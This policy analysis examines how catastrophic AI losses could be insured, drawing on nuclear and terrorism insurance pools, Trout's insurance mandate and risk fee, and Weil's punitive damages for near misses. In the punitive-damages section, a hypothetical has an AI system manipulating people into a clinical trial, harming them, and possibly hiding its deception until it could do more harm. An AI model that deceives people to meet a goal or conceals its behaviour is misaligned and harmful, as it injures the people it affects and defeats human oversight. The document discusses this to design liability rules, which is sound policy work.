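| Average loss | Moderate | Fines and lost reputation can make an ordinary incident expensive |
| Frequency | Enough similar losses to estimate the risk | There is little data, and businesses use AI in very different ways |
| Information | The insurer knows roughly what the customer knows | Insurers struggle to check the system or how the customer manages it |
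| Premium | It covers the cost and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, which hurts small businesses most |
| Coverage limit | High enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Paying for harmful or biased content may offend them |
| Legality | The law permits the cover and makes its scope clear | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

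The first five tests are actuarial, and Jia and colleagues found outright violations only among those five. They call their ratings subjective and expect losses to become frequent enough to study in the medium term. Lists of the tests vary. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists eight tests and merges them into six.

More claims data would help insurers estimate how often losses occur, but it would not reduce the largest possible loss. The Geneva assessment also covers only the risks to businesses, so the largest possible loss would probably be even harder to insure if an insurer also had to cover harm to the public.

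### How much the largest policies could pay

The largest single property and casualty policies pay a few billion dollars, according to Trout, so a company would have to combine several to reach his $20 billion ceiling.

The frontier AI laws in New York and California set their thresholds for a catastrophe well below $20 billion, at just over $1 billion of property damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. If courts awarded $5 million for each death, 50 deaths would cost $250 million, and $20 billion would cover 4,000 deaths.

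But the definitions have no upper limit. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, considers a disaster that kills a million people. At $5 million per death, the awards would total $5 trillion, more than four times the $1.1 trillion surplus that Trout reports for all American property and casualty insurers. A pandemic could cost more still. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion.

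No insurer can cover human extinction at any price. Insurance moves money to the people harmed after a loss, and extinction would leave nobody to claim, pay or spend it. Weil adds that a smaller disaster could still stop the courts from working. Governments cannot insure against extinction either, as Trout (2024) acknowledges in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*.

Insurance might still reduce the risk indirectly, but only for disasters that share causes with insurable accidents.

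### Price-Anderson: nuclear operators share the loss

When the government began licensing commercial nuclear plants, utilities largely refused to build them without affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Today the operator of a large reactor must carry $500 million of private liability cover for each site, which it buys from American Nuclear Insurers.

If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million for each large reactor it owns, in installments of about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors taking part, this second layer totals roughly $15.8 billion, bringing the two layers to about $16.3 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the second layer at about $13 billion, a figure that appears to predate the 2023 inflation adjustment.

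The act caps the industry's liability at the total of the two layers. For damage above that cap at a large commercial reactor, the act promises only that Congress will consider what further compensation is needed, although *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the government as paying a third layer. Victims of a $40 billion accident would have a legal claim to about $16.3 billion, and any compensation beyond that would depend on Congress.

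The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, regulates the safety of nuclear plants. In 1983 the Supreme Court confirmed that states may not regulate the plants' radiation hazards, so a state insurance commissioner has no say in how an operator runs its reactor. The industry also polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the operators, requires its members to join the institute. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) reports that the institute once took warnings to a utility's board and the federal regulator after managers had ignored them, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

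The evidence on moral hazard is mixed. The cap gives operators no financial reason to care about damage beyond $16.3 billion. For damage below the cap, Trout reports that the inspection ratings behind American Nuclear Insurers' surcharges correlate with the federal regulator's findings and the institute's safety index. The insurer can therefore distinguish safer plants from more dangerous ones, though this doesn't prove that the surcharges made any plant safer. The government's fees for indemnifying operators are very unlikely to have improved safety, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output.

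No accident has drawn on the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million for the accident at Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. After inflation, the most that American Nuclear Insurers will cover is not much higher than in 1957, so decades of experience may not bring AI developers much larger policies.

### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act: the Treasury shares the loss

Before September 11, 2001, insurers usually covered terrorism under ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterward, the price Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid per dollar of coverage rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout.

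The federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 voided the terrorism exclusions then in force, including those that state regulators had recently approved, and required commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover, which customers can decline. In return, the Treasury shares the cost of any attack it certifies if insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the lines the act covers. The Treasury then pays 80 percent of the insurer's remaining losses, until insured losses across the industry reach $100 billion in a year.

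Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of covered premiums loses $700 million in an attack. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The Treasury pays the other $400 million.

In 2019 Congress extended the program through 2027. States still license the insurers, review their policies and check their finances, but neither the Treasury nor a commissioner uses the program to set security standards for buildings. The Treasury charges nothing in advance but can recover its payments later through a surcharge on commercial policies, and must do so after smaller attacks. The surcharge doesn't depend on how well a customer protected its property.

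For this reason, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the program a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it has made insured parties less careful. Trout, by contrast, finds that companies have begun to sell models of terrorism risk and that insurers price the risk at least by sector. The Treasury had not certified any attacks by 2025, so nobody knows how the program would work under strain.

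A similar subsidy would be harder to justify for AI developers, because a developer decides how to train, contain and release its models, whereas a landlord can do little to stop a terrorist. If the government shared a developer's losses without setting safety conditions or charging for the risk, the company best able to prevent those losses would have less reason to do so.

### Trout's mandate

Trout proposes that only the few frontier developers should have to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophic risks. Each would need a policy of about $2 billion or more. The insurer could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or systemic harm from the widespread use of AI agents. The insurer would also need a high financial strength rating, so that it could not win business by charging too little for the risk.

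He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its owner. He compares his proposal with a weaker mandate that requires many businesses to carry about $100 million of cover and lets insurers write exclusions. Insurers would readily sell those policies but would exclude the disasters that matter most.

Insurers would probably not sell the larger policies on their own. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects the supply to fail somewhere above $500 million. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they refuse. Such an association makes insurers share a risk that none of them wants, and insurance regulators must approve it.

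A mutual returns its surplus to its members, so it should be cheaper. It could borrow engineers from the developers, as nuclear bodies do from utilities, and pay for safety research that all the developers need. Each member would also have a reason to watch the others, since it would help pay for their accidents. Trout notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety involve mutuals.

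This is the most promising part of the proposal, but a mutual with five members would be fragile. At 10 percent of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost each developer $200 million a year, or $1 billion for all five. One full claim would use up two years of the group's premiums, and a weakness common to several models could produce more than one claim at once. The members would also be rivals that all want to release new models quickly, so they might agree to hold one another to lenient standards. The mutual would need outside reinsurers or a regulator to prevent that.

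The policy's size, $2 billion, is also a compromise. It is large enough to make an insurer take the risk seriously, but it would cover only 5% of a $40 billion disaster.

### A $40 billion loss

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes covering catastrophic AI losses in layers. Ordinary insurers would pay first, followed by an industry mutual and investors, with the government as a backstop. The proportions given for the layers are illustrative. According to the paper, losses in the low tens of billions would strain private markets, but they would cope.

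For a worked example, take the $500 million of private cover from the nuclear system and assume an industry pool of $20 billion.

| Who pays | Amount | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $39.5 billion |
| Industry pool | $20 billion | $19.5 billion |
| The government, the developer or the victims | $19.5 billion | Nothing |

If the pool collected its money after the accident, as the nuclear industry would, five developers would owe $4 billion each. Anthropic took in that much in about three weeks in the third quarter of 2026, but a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would need eight years, so the pool would have to charge according to size. If the accident bankrupted the developer that caused it, the other four would together pay $16 billion and the unpaid amount would rise to $23.5 billion. The nuclear pool spreads the risk of a member failing to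 pay over about 95 reactors.

Collecting in advance avoids this difficulty but takes time. A pool that saved $1 billion a year would need 20 years to reach $20 billion, not counting investment income. Catastrophe bonds could supply some money sooner. Investors deposit cash and earn high interest, but lose some or all of the deposit if a specified disaster happens. The bonds are expensive because the deposit has to cover the full amount promised, and they provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover.

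The rule for who pays the last $19.5 billion would have the most effect on a rich developer's behavior. Under a nuclear-style cap, the industry would owe none of it, and Congress would decide whether to help the victims. If the Treasury instead paid 80 percent, as it does for terrorism, it would pay $15.6 billion and leave $3.9 billion to the industry. With no cap and no federal promise, the victims could seek the money from the developer, and one with $100 billion in assets could pay them in full. A cap at $20.5 billion would remove some of that developer's reason to be careful, because it would no longer face a loss it could afford to pay.

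In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout accepts a cap on liability because premiums would be prohibitive without one, but he wants it set well above what developers could pay. He doubts that raising the cap much above $200 billion would make them more careful. A cap near that level would not limit liability for a $40 billion loss.

### The government as insurer of last resort

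Trout proposed in 2024 that developers pay the government directly for the risk of disasters that no private insurer could cover. Anyone training a model above a certain computing threshold would owe a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. If experts put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from one run at 1 in 10,000, the fee for that risk would be $100 million.

A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and a survey of experts, including the developers' own, would supply the probabilities. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how often the others will give each answer. An answer then earns a score for being more common than the group predicted:

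score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

If 30 percent of experts choose an answer and the group had predicted 15 percent, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the group had predicted 60 percent, the score is about −0.69. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so an honest answer has the best chance of being surprisingly common, provided that most other people are honest too. A developer would still gain from understating the danger of its own models, so the government could leave out that developer's answers when setting the developer's fee.

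The fees could pay for safety research through a matching formula called quadratic financing:

total funding = (√first contribution + √second contribution + …)²

The formula favors research that several companies value. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million, but if one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing.

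The fee would make a developer pay for the risk of extinction before it happened, which insurance can't do. Trout compares it to a tax on pollution. The survey rewards experts for answering honestly, but their honest answers could still all be wrong. Insurers eventually learn from claims whether their estimates were accurate, but survey estimates of disasters that have never happened can't be checked this way. Trout acknowledges that both mechanisms need more testing.

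Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, raises a political objection by questioning the use of public resources to underwrite private technological risk where the public benefit is less clear than for vaccines or renewable energy. Trout answers that governments are already exposed, because they cannot credibly refuse to help victims or rescue an important industry after a disaster, and that charging developers in advance at least makes them contribute. This answer is persuasive if the fee follows the risk, but it fails if developers pay a low flat fee, because they would then have public protection and little reason to be careful.

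### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would instead have courts make developers pay for the risk of an uninsurable disaster when a smaller accident reveals it, because they couldn't pay for the disaster afterward. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay ordinary damages to compensate those patients. It would also pay punitive damages because the accident showed that the system would deceive people, and a more capable system might have hidden this until it could do far more harm.

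He would also hold developers strictly liable, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness. Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that followed standard precautions might owe nothing, even if everyone knew those precautions were inadequate.

The method depends on how many near misses occur for each disaster:

punitive damages per near miss = cost of the disaster ÷ number of near misses

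Under Weil's plan, if a $10 trillion disaster comes with 1,000 near misses, the developer should pay $10 billion for each, which is within Trout's $20 billion limit. With only ten near misses, it would owe $1 trillion for each, which it could not pay. Weil accepts that his plan would then fail for the most extreme risks, and that regulators might have to approve models before release.

In his 2024 paper on uninsurable risks, Trout objects that such damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, that courts' estimates would be erratic, and that developers might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil concedes that courts will need better methods for estimating these risks. In a case over the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, a court would have to decide how likely the same failure was to cause a catastrophe, and experts could easily disagree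 by a factor of a thousand.

California and New York generally do not let insurers pay punitive damages, on the grounds that the wrongdoer should bear the punishment. These damages would still deter a developer that could afford them. But unless the legislature changed the rule, the developer's insurer would have no money at stake in that part of the award, and so no reason to help prevent it.

### What a commissioner would do under a state mandate

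Neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to carry liability insurance, and no such mandate appears to have passed elsewhere or to be close to passing in Congress. One smaller precedent is California's rule that companies testing self-driving cars must show they can pay $5 million, but they can use a bond or proof of their own assets instead of insurance. Trout would regard that choice as a loophole for the richest developers.

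If a state adopted his mandate, its insurance commissioner would have several jobs:

- deciding which insurers and policies meet the requirement
- rejecting policies that exclude the disasters the law names
- reviewing the price, probably with no claims data
- licensing a mutual and checking its capital, if developers formed one in that state
- setting up a joint underwriting association, if nobody would sell the cover

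These jobs would give the commissioner a new power, because a developer could no longer avoid a safety condition by going without insurance. In New York, the AI office could identify the developers required to insure, and insurance staff in the same department could review their policies. The legislature would still have to choose how much cover to require and which risks to include, since a commissioner who made those decisions alone would invite a lawsuit.

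Developers could try to choose their regulator through a risk retention group, a liability insurer owned by businesses with similar risks. A 1986 federal law lets such a group operate in every state with a license from only one, largely free of the other states' insurance rules. A group licensed in Vermont could therefore insure a San Francisco developer without California reviewing its policy. Under the same law, a state can refuse the group's cover as proof of financial responsibility only if it requires that proof for a license or permit. A legislature that wanted this power would have to make insurance a condition of a license to develop or operate a frontier model, and New York's registration system might not be enough.

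A federal law like the draft Great American AI Act could suspend a state licensing requirement because it would count as a state rule on AI development.

### The objections to a mandate

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can price the risk of an individual AI company. Trout agrees that this is hard, but he argues that insurers do reasonably well with dangers they know about, even when the odds are uncertain. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had modeled pandemics for years. Business interruption insurers suffered heavy losses because they had not foreseen long lockdowns, and courts ruled that some exclusions did not apply. A mandate that names the disasters it covers would at least force insurers to study them.

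The comparison with life insurance supports compulsory cover for dangers that specialists can already describe, such as a model helping someone attack a power grid. It is less reassuring about failures that nobody has imagined. Life insurers also had records of earlier epidemics. An AI insurer could start by basing premiums on a developer's size and refusing to cover developers that lack basic precautions, but it might need years to learn which developers were safer.

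Another worry is that insurers would lobby against wider liability for their customers. Trout replies that plaintiffs' lawyers push for wider liability, that courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and that a study of the tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s found little sign of insurers' influence. A better reason for concern, from his own analysis, is that an insurer covering every frontier developer could save money by keeping the industry's standards low, because courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with its industry. Strict liability would remove most of that incentive, since the insurer would pay for the harm regardless of industry practice.

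The most serious objection is that legislators might treat insurance as a replacement for regulation. Trout calls this concern warranted but points out that private and public rules can reinforce each other. The example of the nuclear industry supports his point, since the industry's own inspectors could threaten to go to a federal agency with the power to shut down a plant, but no regulator has that power over AI developers, even in New York.

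Developers might also accept compulsory insurance in exchange for a cap on liability. Weil argues that a nuclear-style cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. If it is meant to prevent disasters, a cap removes the incentive to prevent the largest ones, and Weil thinks no regulator yet knows how to write rules that would make frontier AI safe. A legislature that agreed to a cap would therefore need a separate safety regulator with the power to stop dangerous activities, because an insurance commissioner does not fill that role.
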